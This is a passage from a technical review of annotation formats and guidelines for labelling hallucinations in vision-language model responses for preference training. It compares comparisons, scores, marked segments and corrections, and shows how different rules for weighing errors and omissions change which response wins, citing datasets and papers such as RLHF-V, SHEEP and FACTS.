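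Zhang and colleagues tell annotators to consider all the criteria together and rank the responses by hand, rather than calculate the ranking from the scores. Two annotators may give the same scores and still rank the responses differently, because one cares more about accuracy and the other about helpfulness. If everyone uses the score levels in the same way, a team can use the scores to distinguish this from a disagreement about the facts, which it couldn't do with rankings alone.

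When responses tie because all are equally poor, annotators write a correct answer, which becomes the preferred response. In one case, a multiple-choice question conflicted with its own options, so the annotators rejected every model's answer and supplied a more accurate one. When responses tie because all are equally good, annotators create a worse one by inserting errors. They change some of the content in a long text or give a wrong option for a multiple-choice question.

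The published guideline does not quite match this account. Under its rule for ties, annotators only have to write a negative example, whether the tied responses are good or poor. An annotator who followed the rule literally when all four answers were wrong would write a fifth wrong answer.

Errors that people insert may also differ from those that models make. In SHEEP, Mickus and colleagues found that answers with deliberate human mistakes more often had exactly one marked passage, while one group of model-written answers more often had three or more. Training a reward model on single planted errors may therefore give it few examples like response A, which combines a wrong count with several doubtful inferences.

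For training, Zhang and colleagues turn every two responses with different ranks into a preference pair. Ordinary DPO gives a narrow preference, such as rank 3 over rank 4, the same weight as rank 1 over rank 4. They therefore vary β, the constant in the DPO formula, from pair to pair:

β(δ) = β₀ × (1 + w × (1 − e^(−kδ)))

Here β₀ is the starting value, δ is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one, and w and k are settings the developers choose. When δ is zero, β equals β₀. As δ grows, β approaches but never exceeds (1 + w)β₀, so clear preferences influence training more. The formula does not use the annotators' own scores, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the separate scores and ranking reasons remain "underutilized in current alignment algorithms".

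The annotators' written reasons did help, because the reward model learned to write critiques from them. GPT-4o expanded the annotators' short notes, with instructions not to speculate. On a test set of 170 pairs, a reward model trained only on the pairs chose the annotators' preferred response 75% of the time. Training on the original notes raised this to 79%, and training on the expanded notes raised it to 85%. The gain from the original notes is only about seven pairs, so only the larger gain from the expanded notes is convincing.

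Accuracy reached 93% when the reward model had access to the annotators' notes during the test. Because a note such as "miscounts the apples" reveals much of the verdict, this result is better evidence that the notes are informative than that the model can check a picture.

### Marked segments

Annotators can also mark the faulty text itself. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024) introduced M-HalDetect, a dataset annotated this way. The model InstructBLIP generated four descriptions for each of 4,000 photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes. Annotators divided the 16,000 descriptions into segments, often shorter than a sentence, and gave each segment one of four labels.

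"Accurate" means the objects are in the image and the response describes them and their relationships correctly. "Inaccurate" covers objects that are not there, wrong descriptions and implausible interpretations. "Analysis" is for plausible interpretation that goes beyond what is visible, and "Unsure" is a last resort for segments the annotator cannot classify.

In response A, annotators would probably label the claims about the doctor and the rain "Analysis", since both are plausible readings of the scene. The claim that the street is possibly in Paris is harder to label, because "Unsure" records the annotator's own doubt and no label exists for a hedge in the response. An annotator could choose "Analysis" or "Inaccurate", reasoning in the second case that a sign in English makes Paris implausible.

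Giving inference its own label lets a team decide later whether unsupported claims count as errors. Gunjal and colleagues trained one reward model with "Analysis" merged into "Accurate" and another with the two labels separate. The first model tended to give commentary very high scores, and they suspect this is because harmless commentary is easier to recognise than accurate description. They used the second model to choose among responses.

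They also trained InstructBLIP directly on the segments, with a variant of DPO that needs no second response:

loss for an accurate segment = −log sigmoid( β log(π/π_ref) )

loss for an inaccurate segment = −log sigmoid( −β log(π/π_ref) )

The notation is the same as in ordinary DPO, except that π and π_ref here are the probabilities of one segment, given the image, the prompt and everything earlier in the response. Minimising the loss makes accurate segments more probable and inaccurate ones less so.

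Gunjal and colleagues ran this training twice, once ignoring the segments labelled "Analysis" and once penalising them as inaccurate. They then checked descriptions of 50 new images by hand and calculated the share of the text that was true, excluding analysis. This share was 71% before training, 83% after training that ignored analysis, and 70% after training that penalised it.

Their explanation is that InstructBLIP often ended a description with a sentence of commentary. Training it to avoid that sentence may have made it keep describing after it had run out of accurate things to say. The result comes from 50 images and one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about models in general. But it does show that a project that counts inferences as errors can't assume the rest of the description will become more accurate.

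Some detail in the labels is lost before training. To train on whole sentences, Gunjal and colleagues labelled a sentence inaccurate if any segment in it was inaccurate. Response A's sentence about the apples and the sign would be labelled inaccurate, although it quotes the sign correctly. Gunjal and colleagues found few such mixed sentences in their data. They also labelled sentences with an "Unsure" segment inaccurate, which treated the annotator's doubt as an error in the response.

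Unmarked words counted as accurate, so annotators did not have to mark every connecting word or opening phrase such as "The image features". But any error an annotator overlooked also counted as accurate, and training would then make that error more likely.

In *ViGoR*, Yan, Bai and colleagues used the sentence as the unit of annotation from the start. Their annotators assessed 15,440 image descriptions written by a version of LLaVA. For each faulty sentence, they chose the type of error from a list that included invented objects, wrong attributes, wrong relationships, wrong locations and unreasonable conjectures. They also judged whether the sentence was creative, meaning it offered a thoughtful and reasonable interpretation. They assessed the level of detail in the whole description and listed what was missing, since annotators can't highlight what a response leaves out.

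If an image shows a man in a white coat, one annotator might mark "The man is a doctor" as an unreasonable conjecture while another credits it as a reasonable interpretation. This disagreement might never show up if annotators only compare whole responses. If they label each sentence, a team can search for sentences that one person called creative and another called faulty, and use them to revise the guideline.

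The type of image also affects how well people can annotate. Yan and colleagues first tried photographs of complex scenes from ADE20K, but found that these demanded too much of annotators and switched to simpler ones from COCO. The change makes marking easier but yields fewer labels for crowded scenes, where errors are hardest to spot.

The reward model in ViGoR scores one sentence at a time, with everything before it as context. Yan and colleagues compared this with a version that gave a single negative score to any description with a faulty sentence. On MME, a benchmark of short questions about images, LLaVA scored 960.1 without either reward model, 1,027.4 with the whole-description version and 1,309.3 with sentence scores.

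This comparison probably overstates the advantage of marking sentences. The rule for whole descriptions gives a description with one bad sentence out of ten the same score as one with ten bad sentences, but a human ranking could distinguish them. The paper also reports 1,309.3 as the score of the complete system, which uses an automatic object detector as well as human labels, so some of the gain may come from the detector.

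Newer datasets mark errors at more than one level. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) is a test set for programs that detect errors in captions. It labels each sentence as correct or incorrect, marks hallucinated segments and sorts them into categories such as number, direction and text. Its captions come from recent models, whose errors are often "not immediately apparent at first glance". As models improve, annotators will have to search harder for each error, and the lack of a mark will be weaker evidence that the text is correct.

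*Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (2025) describes a training method whose data include the position of the target text and the location of the evidence, given as a bounding box (a rectangle around part of the image). Training ignores the rest of the text. Boxes would also help human annotators. If someone marks "three apples" and draws a box around the basket, a colleague who disagrees knows where to look.

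Annotators disagree much more when they mark text than when they compare responses, but not all of the disagreement is about the facts. According to *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, 80–86% of the characters marked as hallucination in SHEEP, depending on the language, were marked by only one of the three annotators. One cause was that annotators were unsure where an error ends, and some marks included accurate details along with a wrong attribute.

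Suppose three annotators all notice the miscount in response A. One marks "three", another "three apples", and the third "The basket holds three apples". Counting spaces, these spans are 5, 12 and 29 characters long. Only the third annotator marked 17 of those 29 characters, or 59%, even though all three found the same error.

Mickus and colleagues therefore measure separately whether annotators agree that an answer contains a hallucination and whether they agree on the span. A guideline can also reduce the problem by telling annotators to mark the shortest text that must change to make the claim true, which in the apples example is the word "three".

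### Corrections

If a response says "three" when the right number is two, marking "three" as wrong does not give the model the correct number. Yu, Yao and colleagues raise this objection to M-HalDetect in *RLHF-V*, for which annotators rewrote the faulty segments. The corrected response then forms a preference pair with the original, with the correction as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one.

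They chose this format partly because they think annotators can't reliably rank long answers. In their example, two responses describe a clock tower with flags. One gives the time as 11:50 and gets the colours of the flags wrong. The other gives the time as about 11:20, puts the flags in the wrong corner and mentions people who are not there. The clock actually shows 15:26. Annotators may not agree on which response is better, and even if they do, the label will not contain the correct time.

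Yu and colleagues express the difference between a preferred and a rejected response as a sum:

Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n

Two separately written responses can differ in what people actually prefer (Y_p), such as accuracy, in superficial patterns that happen to accompany preferred responses (Y_s), such as frequent use of a certain word, and in random variation in phrasing (Y_n). Training should teach the model Y_p, but a ranking of the two responses mixes all three. In a corrected pair, most of the wording is identical, so the difference should consist largely of Y_p.

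In the invented pair, a comparison teaches the model to prefer B to A, although B is accurate but says very little. A correction changes "three apples" to "two apples" and makes the corrected A the preferred response. The model can then learn to count properly without learning to leave out the sign.

To concentrate training on the corrections, Yu and colleagues changed how DPO calculates the probability of a response. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Ordinary DPO adds up the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities with equal weight. Yu and colleagues give the corrected tokens more:

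log π(response) = (1/N) × [ sum of log p over unchanged tokens + γ × sum of log p over corrected tokens ]

N = number of unchanged tokens + γ × number of corrected tokens

Here p is the probability of a token given the image, the prompt and the preceding text, and γ is 5. Dividing by N prevents longer responses from getting higher scores. If each of Response A's 43 words were one token and the annotator changed only "three", N would be 42 + 5 × 1 = 47. The changed word would make up 5/47 (11%) of the total weight, compared with 1/43 (2%) under equal weights.

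The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two responses. Everything before "three" has the same probability in both versions and cancels out. The probabilities of the words after it differ only because those words follow a different number. An error that the annotator overlooked appears in both versions, so it has little effect on training. In M-HalDetect, by contrast, the same oversight would count as approval.

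Yu and colleagues collected corrections to about 1,400 responses from a model called Muffin. The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%.

The headline result, a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate from training on these data, is a relative drop and covers only hallucinated objects. In a human evaluation of 146 responses, the share with a hallucinated object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share with any type of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative drop of about 26%.

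The corrections accounted for only part of the improvement. Yu and colleagues also trained Muffin on VQAv2, a set of questions about images with short answers written by people, and this alone reduced the overall rate to 65.1%, which is half of the total drop. Ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs gave 57.5%, so the extra weight on corrected tokens lowered the rate by a further two percentage points, or about three responses out of 146. The evidence for collecting corrections is therefore stronger than the evidence for giving corrected tokens extra weight.

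Yu and colleagues also trained their model on 2,200 of the comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF instead of the corrections. They report that 200 corrections gave about the same hallucination rate as roughly ten times as many comparisons. The test was somewhat uneven because the corrections addressed Muffin's own mistakes, while the comparisons used responses from a different model. The models and results are from an early stage of the field, but the argument about what each label contains does not depend on them.

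Corrections, unlike the other formats, require annotators to choose how to repair an unsupported claim. For "The man is a doctor", one annotator might delete the sentence, another might write "The man may be a doctor", and another might write "The man is wearing a white coat". All three agree that the claim is unsupported, but the preference pairs made from their corrections would teach the model to omit such claims, to hedge them, or to describe what is visible instead. A guideline should specify which repair to use, or the model will learn a mixture of them.

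Annotators also need to know more to correct a claim than to reject it. In a small or blurred photograph, they may be able to see that a clock does not show 11:50 but not be able to read the exact time. The guideline should allow a less specific correction, such as "The tower has a clock", so that annotators do not guess the time.

A rewritten response can introduce new errors or drop accurate details. Alqahtani and colleagues had model judges check existing preference pairs for these problems. Under their rubric, the preferred response should reduce the identified hallucination, keep the essential supported content and avoid adding an important new error. A second human annotator could check a colleague's corrections using the same criteria.

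Later methods also keep the difference between responses small and targeted. In *HII-DPO* (2026), the two responses are identical up to one sentence, where the preferred version is accurate and the rejected one mentions at least one object that isn't there. The model being trained writes both versions. The paper argues that a long rejected response may contain much accurate information, which training on the whole text would discourage along with the error.

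Having the model write both versions also answers a criticism in *P²-DPO* (2026), which calls existing preference pairs "off-policy" and "vision-agnostic". Off-policy text comes from somewhere other than the model being trained. A human correction may use wording the model would rarely produce, so learning to prefer it may do little to change what the model usually writes. *P²-DPO* has the model generate its own pairs and reports better results than strong baselines that use human feedback, with a comparable amount of data.

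A model can learn from a vision-agnostic pair without using the image. If annotators often change "three" to "two", for example, the model may just learn to output "two" more often. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), which follows RLHF-V in concentrating on corrected text, addresses this by adding pairs that keep the response the same and change the image. The model learns to give the response a higher probability with the original image than with a distorted copy. Developers can make these pairs automatically from corrections that annotators have already written.

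| Format | Annotator's effort | Training signal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Lowest: read two responses and choose one | One preference for a whole response over another | Annotators can agree for different reasons, and nobody can tell |
| Scores, ranking and reasons | High: several scores and notes for each response, then a ranking | Many pairs, plus reasons from which a reward model can learn to write critiques | People use the levels differently, and common training methods ignore most of the scores |
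| Marked segments | High: check every part of the text and label it | A verdict on each segment or sentence | Boundaries vary, and the label does not supply the right answer |
| Corrections | Highest for each error: find it, work out what is true and rewrite the text | A pair that differs mainly where the error was | Several repairs may be valid, and annotators may not know the right answer |

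## Combining errors, omissions and usefulness into one preference

Two annotators can agree about every claim in the invented pair and still choose different responses. One chooses B because it contains no mistakes, while the other chooses A because it reports the sign and the coat, which they think matters more than a few wrong details. They disagree about how to weigh errors against omissions and usefulness, so a clearer definition of an error would not resolve the disagreement.

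A guideline can have annotators choose the response with the fewest errors or the smallest share of wrong claims. It can also have them subtract errors from correct claims, weight errors by severity, or consider usefulness only when accuracy is tied. Or it can call for one overall judgement, as Zhang and colleagues did when annotators ranked responses for MM-RLHF. An overall judgement can take account of anything that matters, but each annotator then decides how much each factor counts.

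### Counting errors and correct claims

The table applies three of these rules to the invented pair, under each definition of an error. A's figure comes first.

| Rule | Only contradicted claims are errors | Unsupported claims are errors too, unless hedged | Hedged claims get no exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | B wins (1 to 0) | B wins (3 to 0) | B wins (4 to 0) |
| Lowest error rate | B wins (12.5% to 0%) | B wins (37.5% to 0%) | B wins (50% to 0%) |
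| Correct claims minus errors | A wins (6 to 3) | B wins (2 to 3) | B wins (0 to 3) |

B wins on the number and share of errors under either rule, but the result of subtracting errors from correct claims depends on what counts as an error. If only contradicted claims count, A scores 7 − 1 = 6 against B's 3. If unsupported claims count too, A scores 5 − 3 = 2 and loses. Changing the rule on inference would therefore reverse the preference, even if the annotators still agreed with their earlier reading of the picture.

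A's score of 6 is generous, since the doctor, the rain and Paris count as correct only because the picture does not refute them. If annotators ignored unsupported claims, A would score 4 − 1 = 3 and tie with B. The score also depends on how annotators divide the text. If they split "wet from rain" in two and reject only the rain, A scores 6 − 3 = 3 under the middle definition and again ties with B.

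Subtraction also assumes that one correct claim makes up for one error. Let w be the number of correct claims needed to make up for an error. If only contradicted claims count as errors, A wins when 7 − w > 3, or w < 4. If unsupported claims also count unless hedged, A wins when 5 − 3w > 3, or w < 2/3. Someone who thinks an error outweighs five correct details would choose B under every definition. Few annotators could state their w, and it probably differs between an image of a basket of apples and one of a medicine label.

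Comparing the number of errors can also give a different result from comparing the share of claims that are wrong. If B calls the bicycle a motorcycle and only contradicted claims count as errors, each response has one error, but the error rate is one claim in eight for A and one in three for B. A model could lower its error rate by adding safe statements such as "There is a street." Subtracting errors from true statements rewards the same padding, since every true statement adds a point.

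### What a response leaves out

Response B does not mention the sign, the apples, the white coat or the dark patch. Whether these are omissions depends on what the prompt, "Describe this picture", called for. If annotators expect the sign and the apples and count each omission as an error, B has two errors. If only contradicted claims count against A, it has one error and now wins even under the fewest-errors rule. If unsupported claims also count unless hedged, A has three errors and B still wins. If annotators expect the coat and the dark patch as well, B has four errors and A wins again.

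A mentions the apples but gets the number wrong. If the expected fact is that the basket holds two apples, A has both made an error and omitted the fact. Counting both would give A two errors and tie it with B when only contradicted claims count. A guideline should specify whether to penalize one mistake as both an error and an omission.

Many measures of factual accuracy avoid these problems by leaving omissions out. *FactBench* (2024), a benchmark for text-only models, breaks responses into small units and checks each against evidence from the web. It does not measure recall, the share of relevant information that a response includes. The paper lists this as a limitation, especially for open-ended questions, which have no obvious list of facts that an answer should contain. Requests to describe a picture are very open-ended in this sense.

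A narrower prompt makes the omission easier to identify. If the user asks "How many apples are there?", A gives the wrong number and B does not answer. B still wins if annotators prefer the response with the fewest errors. This is partly reasonable, because a reader of B will know the question is unanswered, while a reader of A may believe there are three apples.

The rule is harder to defend if A instead reads "There are two apples. The man is a doctor." A now answers the question correctly but adds an unsupported claim. If unsupported claims count as errors, A has one error and B has none, so annotators following the rule would choose B, which never mentions apples. Many annotators would ignore the rule here, and others would follow it. The guideline can prevent that split by having annotators check whether each response answers the question before they count errors.

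Alqahtani and colleagues try to separate brevity from omission by prompting model judges to reject a rewritten response that "loses essential correct content", but not to reject one only because it is shorter. In one of their examples, the original response describes a child with a red umbrella and a dog nearby. The rewrite says only that the child is holding an umbrella, and the judge should approve it because the picture didn't support the dog or the colour. Response B is harder to judge by this standard because it leaves out the sign, which the picture does support, so someone still has to decide whether the sign is essential.

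### How serious an error is

Changing the prompt can also change the severity of an error. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and GPT-4V score hallucinations as minor (1 point), moderate (2) or major (3). A minor hallucination concerns a small detail, a moderate one is noticeable but leaves the scene understandable, and a major one "fundamentally alters the viewer's understanding of the scene". Alqahtani and colleagues use the same three levels, but define major errors as central ones, including wrong counts, that substantially change the answer.

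If the prompt is "Describe this picture", the extra apple is probably a minor error under both scales. If the prompt is "How many apples are there?", it is a major error under the scale that refers to the answer, because the number is the whole answer. Under the scale that refers to the scene, a literal annotator could still call it minor, since the scene is still a man, a bicycle and some apples. The scale that refers to the answer suits preference labels better, because each label concerns a response to a particular prompt.

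Some projects rank errors by type. Xiao and colleagues argue that correcting invented objects should sometimes take priority over correcting wrong colours. In *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025), three experts used a similar order to compare a model trained with the CHiP method with one trained by ordinary DPO. They treated invented objects as more severe than wrong attributes or mistakes about the environment. They rated the two models equal on 63.5% of the samples, so the order could have decided the result on at most the remaining 36.5%.

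Ranking errors by type is quick and works for many descriptions. Inventing a dog outside the shop usually matters more than getting the colour of the man's coat wrong. But if the user asks what colour the coat is, the wrong colour matters more. A wrong colour can also be dangerous, as when a response tells a pedestrian that a red light is green. Annotators may also disagree about an error's type, since the extra apple could be an invented object or a wrong number.

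*Tone Matters* bases severity on how confident and specific an unsupported statement is. GPT-4o-mini scores each response from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more explicit fabrication of the detail the user asked about. On such a scale, "possibly in Paris" would be less severe than "in Paris", whereas ranking errors by type would make them equally severe. However, confidence alone is a poor measure of consequences. A firm, unsupported statement that a basket holds three apples is much less dangerous than "the light may be green", even though it is more confident.

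The method of combining error scores can change which response wins. Suppose B again calls the bicycle a motorcycle, which is a moderate error. Suppose also that unsupported claims count as errors unless hedged, and that A makes minor errors about the apples and the rain and a moderate error about the doctor.

| Way of combining severity scores | Response A | Response B | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
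| Add them | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 2 | B |
| Divide the sum by the number of errors | 4/3 = 1.33 | 2/1 = 2 | A |
| Divide the sum by the number of sentences | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/1 = 2 | A |

Alqahtani and colleagues average severity over the errors, and Xiao and colleagues average it over the sentences to limit the effect of length. Both use the result to adjust training on pairs whose preferred response is already fixed. Either average would be a poor rule for choosing the preferred response. With an average over errors, adding a minor error to a response with one major error lowers its severity from 3 to 2. With an average over sentences, a major error counts for less in a longer response.

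In Xiao and colleagues' version of DPO, the severity score S multiplies the term for the rejected response:

loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log(π/π_ref) for preferred − S × log(π/π_ref) for rejected ] )

Setting S to 1 gives ordinary DPO. If response A were rejected, its score of 0.67 would give its term less weight than in ordinary DPO, even though the response has three errors.

Alqahtani and colleagues trained LLaVA on the same pairs with and without this weighting. On Object HalBench, which measures how often responses mention objects that are not in the image, the score fell from 53.0 before training to 37.7 with ordinary DPO and 38.0 with severity weighting. They did not repeat the runs, so a 0.3-point difference is not evidence for either method. Severity labels may still help annotators choose between two flawed responses, but this experiment gives a team little reason to collect them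 for training alone.

### Putting accuracy first

Sun and colleagues told crowdworkers to judge accuracy first and use helpfulness only to break ties, so the crowdworkers did not have to weigh errors against useful details. If annotators count more kinds of error, two long responses will tie less often, and helpfulness will decide fewer comparisons. Telling annotators to ignore trivial errors makes ties more common, so helpfulness decides more comparisons.

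The grading scale for MMHal-Bench, the benchmark from the same project, applies a slightly different rule. An uninformative response without hallucination scores 3 out of 6, while a very informative response with hallucination scores 2. Response B would therefore score higher than A, however uninformative it was. But when both responses contain hallucinations, the score depends only on how informative each one is. A very informative response with four errors scores 2, and a somewhat informative one with a single error scores 1. A crowdworker following the written instruction would normally choose the response with one error.

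The main argument for putting accuracy first, and the reason stated in the crowdworkers' instruction, is that errors mislead users. This is convincing when the reader cannot check the picture. Someone who reads B may realise that it leaves things out and ask about the sign, but someone who is told that the man is a doctor has no reason to ask again.

Omissions can mislead too, though. If a blind pedestrian asks whether anything is blocking the pavement, a reply that mentions the shop but not the bicycle suggests that the way is clear. Some errors do the user no harm. A user who wants to know whether the shop opens on Sundays learns this from A's report of the sign, and the number of apples makes no difference. The argument therefore supports prioritizing only errors that could affect what the user believes or does about the question.

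The training results do not show that accuracy-first labels make models more accurate. On MMHal-Bench, Sun and colleagues' smaller model hallucinated in 67% of responses after supervised training and 68% after training on preferences. The larger model went from 55% to 57%. The benchmark has 96 questions, so these differences amount to one or two responses. The average score still rose, from 1.76 to 2.05 for the smaller model and from 2.43 to 2.53 for the larger. Since the hallucination rate did not fall, the gain must have come from more informative responses.

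The main objection to putting accuracy first is that it favours short, safe answers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive responses can score well on MMHal-Bench, and recommend using it alongside a more general benchmark. Their own model did not become evasive, but they also trained it with a length penalty, which affects how long a model's responses are.

Fu and colleagues provide a closer test of whether models become more cautious, although they trained on RLHF-V's corrections rather than accuracy-first comparisons. They trained LLaVA-1.6 with ordinary DPO and with CHiP, which puts extra weight on corrected text and also trains on distorted images.

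| Measure | Before training | Ordinary DPO | CHiP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with an invented object, Object HalBench | 14.1% | 11.0% | 4.9% |
| Objects recalled, Object HalBench | 55.0% | 52.8% | 49.0% |
| Average response length, Object HalBench | 164 | 160 | 151 |
| Objects covered, AMBER | 61.0% | 61.0% | 57.8% |

With CHiP, responses on Object HalBench became 8% shorter and object recall fell by 11%. Fu and colleagues consider the lengths comparable. They examined the responses by hand and found that the model tended not to mention ambiguous or uncertain objects. The objection is therefore partly right, since the model became more cautious, but its descriptions remained long.

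Ordinary DPO used the same corrections and left coverage on AMBER unchanged, though it reduced recall slightly on Object HalBench, so the labels alone did not produce the more cautious answers. To isolate the effect of putting accuracy first, a team would have to label the same pairs under that rule and under another, then train one model on each set of labels. Neither project did this, so the main argument for putting accuracy first is still the harm that errors do to people who read the answers.

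### Keeping accuracy and coverage as separate labels

A project can postpone the choice by recording accuracy and coverage separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, does this in the part that uses images. For each of about 1,500 questions, human annotators listed the relevant facts and marked as essential those that a satisfactory answer must include. A model judge then decides separately whether each response covers the essential facts and whether it avoids contradicting the list, common knowledge or the image. Only a response that passes both checks counts as accurate.

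Separate verdicts on coverage and contradictions show differences that the combined score hides. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had similar combined scores of 46.1% and 44.1%, with margins of error of about 3.5 points. But Gemini 3 Pro included the essential facts more often (68.4% vs. 59.9%), while GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% vs. 57.3%).

The combined score also ignores how severe an error is. In one example, a response describing an alphabet mural covers all four essential facts. It fails because it says the artist's signature is in small white letters inside the mural, when the name is in black letters below it.

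Suppose the essential facts for the invented picture are the man, the bicycle, the shop and the words on the sign. A covers all four but contradicts the picture about the apples, while B covers only three and makes no errors. If a response must include every essential fact, both fail and the combined score gives no reason to prefer either. Cheng and colleagues used a threshold of half the essential facts when they checked their coverage judge against human raters. B passes at that threshold, but A still fails because of its error about the apples.

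A team must combine separate accuracy and coverage labels into one preference before ordinary DPO can use them. If one response is better on both, the team prefers that response. In the invented pair, each response is better on one label, so a team could discard the pair, put accuracy first, or require a minimum level of coverage. Separate labels let the team make this choice once for the whole dataset and change it later without asking annotators to look at the pictures again, but they require the extra work of writing a list of essential facts for every prompt.

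*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead stores a written criterion with each preference. Annotators choose the better response by that criterion or record a tie. For the invented pair, "makes fewer unsupported claims" would favour B, and "tells the reader what the sign says" would favour A. Both labels can be in the dataset without conflict because the reward model receives the criterion along with the responses.

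This removes much of the uncertainty about which quality to judge, but annotators still have to interpret the criterion. Jin and colleagues had three annotators label each item in a benchmark covering images, video, audio and other media. The researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, and then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted.

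## Writing the instructions, piloting them and training annotators

Once a team has decided what counts as an error, what annotators mark and how errors combine into a preference, it has to explain these decisions to people who took no part in them. It does this mainly through a written guideline, but also through practice items, training sessions and answers to annotators' questions.

The team also has to decide how much of the annotators' own opinion it wants. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) distinguishes two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, the team settles on one view, writes rules so that every annotator applies it, and treats disagreement as a fault. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views and the team keeps their disagreements as useful information.

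Accuracy suits the prescriptive approach, because the number of apples in a basket does not depend on who is looking. A team can also set rules for harder cases, such as that a white coat is never enough to call someone a doctor. Readers can differ on what is helpful, though. One may want a single sentence about the invented picture and another may want every detail, so a team with both kinds of user has reason to record the difference.

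The annotation form for Multimodal RewardBench combines the two approaches. In the first two questions, Yasunaga and colleagues ask about major errors in each response and define the term. In the third, they ask for an overall assessment of helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and other qualities, but don't say how much weight to give each. If two annotators answer the third question differently, one may have misread the picture, or they may have different tastes. Guideline writers can avoid some of this confusion by stating which questions have a right answer and which depend on the annotator's preference.

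The SHEEP guideline is mostly prescriptive but leaves some room for judgment. Mickus and colleagues tell annotators to mark only the characters that would have to change and to avoid marking whole sentences "unless absolutely necessary", but add that these are not rigid rules. In one published record, a model answers in French that a black sheep is grazing with its head lowered. One annotator marked four short passages, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked all 168 characters of the response. All three called the error an invention, and none clearly broke the instructions.

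### What a guideline needs

After the definition, annotators need to know the order in which to apply the rules. For the invented pair, a workable order is to read the prompt, check response A claim by claim, do the same for response B, and only then compare them. For each claim, the annotator first checks whether the picture contradicts it. If not, the annotator checks whether the picture supports it, and applies the rule on hedges last. Without a fixed order, one annotator might excuse "possibly in Paris" at once because of the hedge, while another looks for a landmark first and marks the claim.

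Yasunaga and colleagues build part of this order into their form. Annotators judge each response separately and briefly explain any major problem before they compare the two. This probably makes the comparison more careful, since someone who has already decided that A is better may read A's response less critically. The team can also examine the explanations when annotators disagree.

Examples work best in pairs, with one case on each side of a boundary. The sign in the invented picture, "OPEN 7 DAYS", supports the claim that the shop opens on Sundays but not the claim that it is open now, because the sign gives no hours. An annotator who sees only the first example might accept any claim about opening times, while one who sees both can work out the rule and apply it to a museum or a petrol station. The part of the SHEEP guideline that describes the types of error gives only examples of mistakes.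 Acceptable statements appear only in the discussion of inference, so annotators see fewer examples of what they should leave alone.

An "I don't know" option is more useful if the items that receive it are followed up. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023) describes a second round of checking for such items. Its dataset, PHD, contains 300 short encyclopedia articles written by ChatGPT, with no images. Annotators first checked each article against Wikipedia alone and labeled it unverifiable if Wikipedia did not settle a claim. They then checked the unverifiable articles against official websites from the first page of Google results, after which they had to label every article factual or non-factual.

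A team could use the same two steps for pictures. An annotator who can't tell what a chest X-ray shows would answer "I don't know", and the item would go to a radiologist. The option causes few problems if annotators use it for a few items that need special knowledge. If one annotator uses it for a third of the street scenes, the team should find out whether the images are poor or the annotator is avoiding hard decisions.

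Yasunaga and colleagues allow "I don't know" on the form, but in the paper they describe the correctness judgements as yes or no and take the majority of three. They do not say how they handle a split of one yes, one no and one "I don't know". Counting "I don't know" as "no major error" would treat an unsure annotator as having approved the response, so a guideline, or at least the team's own notes, should cover this case before annotation starts.

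Labels that combine two different reasons cause similar trouble. In *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) had GPT-4 insert errors into true sentences from biographies, then had annotators identify the type of error. Annotators were to enter 0 if the new sentence was ungrammatical or contained no hallucination. A sentence with bad grammar and a false date would therefore get the same label as a correct one.

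*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset by some of the same researchers, used the same kind of label and had more zeros in Turkish and Hindi than in English and Arabic. The researchers attribute this largely to grammatical errors that the model made when it altered relationships in those languages, but the label alone does not show how many zeros had this cause. For image data, a team should record "this response has no errors" separately from "this item is unusable", for example because the picture failed to load or the response is in the wrong language.

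SHEEP's annotators had a comment box for problems such as ungrammatical answers, answers in the wrong language and cases where they felt especially uncertain. They also had to write "No hallucination" there when they found nothing to mark. This distinguished answers they had read and approved from answers they had skipped by accident, since both would otherwise be unmarked.

Comments are only useful if someone answers them and everybody sees the answer. Mickus and colleagues collected data in four languages but asked for comments in English so that the whole team could read them. Annotators also shared a list of frequently asked questions, could contact the organisers directly, and could edit earlier entries. Being able to edit matters when a ruling arrives late. If someone asks in the third week whether a reflection in a shop window counts as an object in the picture, annotators will already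 have labelled some reflections by their own rules. The team can date each ruling and list the earlier items it affects so that annotators can correct them. Otherwise, items labelled before the ruling will follow a different guideline from those labelled after it.

### Five types of error and the boundaries between them

Mickus and colleagues wanted a list of error types that covered most mistakes but was short enough to apply to single words. They merged some categories from earlier lists and dropped others, such as one for errors about gender, leaving five categories.

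| Type | When annotators use it | When they use another type | Example for the invented picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | The object, property or event is not in the image | Something is there, but the response describes it wrongly: mischaracterization | "A dog is lying by the door" |
| Mischaracterization | Something in the image has the wrong type, colour, identity, activity or position | Nothing in the image matches: invention | "The man is sitting on the pavement" |
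| Misread text | The response misquotes or alters text that is visible in the image | The image contains no such text: invention | "The sign reads 'OPEN 5 DAYS'" |
| Miscounting | The number of visible items is wrong | The number comes from misread writing: misread text | "The basket holds three apples" |
| Other | Nothing else fits, and the annotator explains why in a comment | Any of the four types above fits | |

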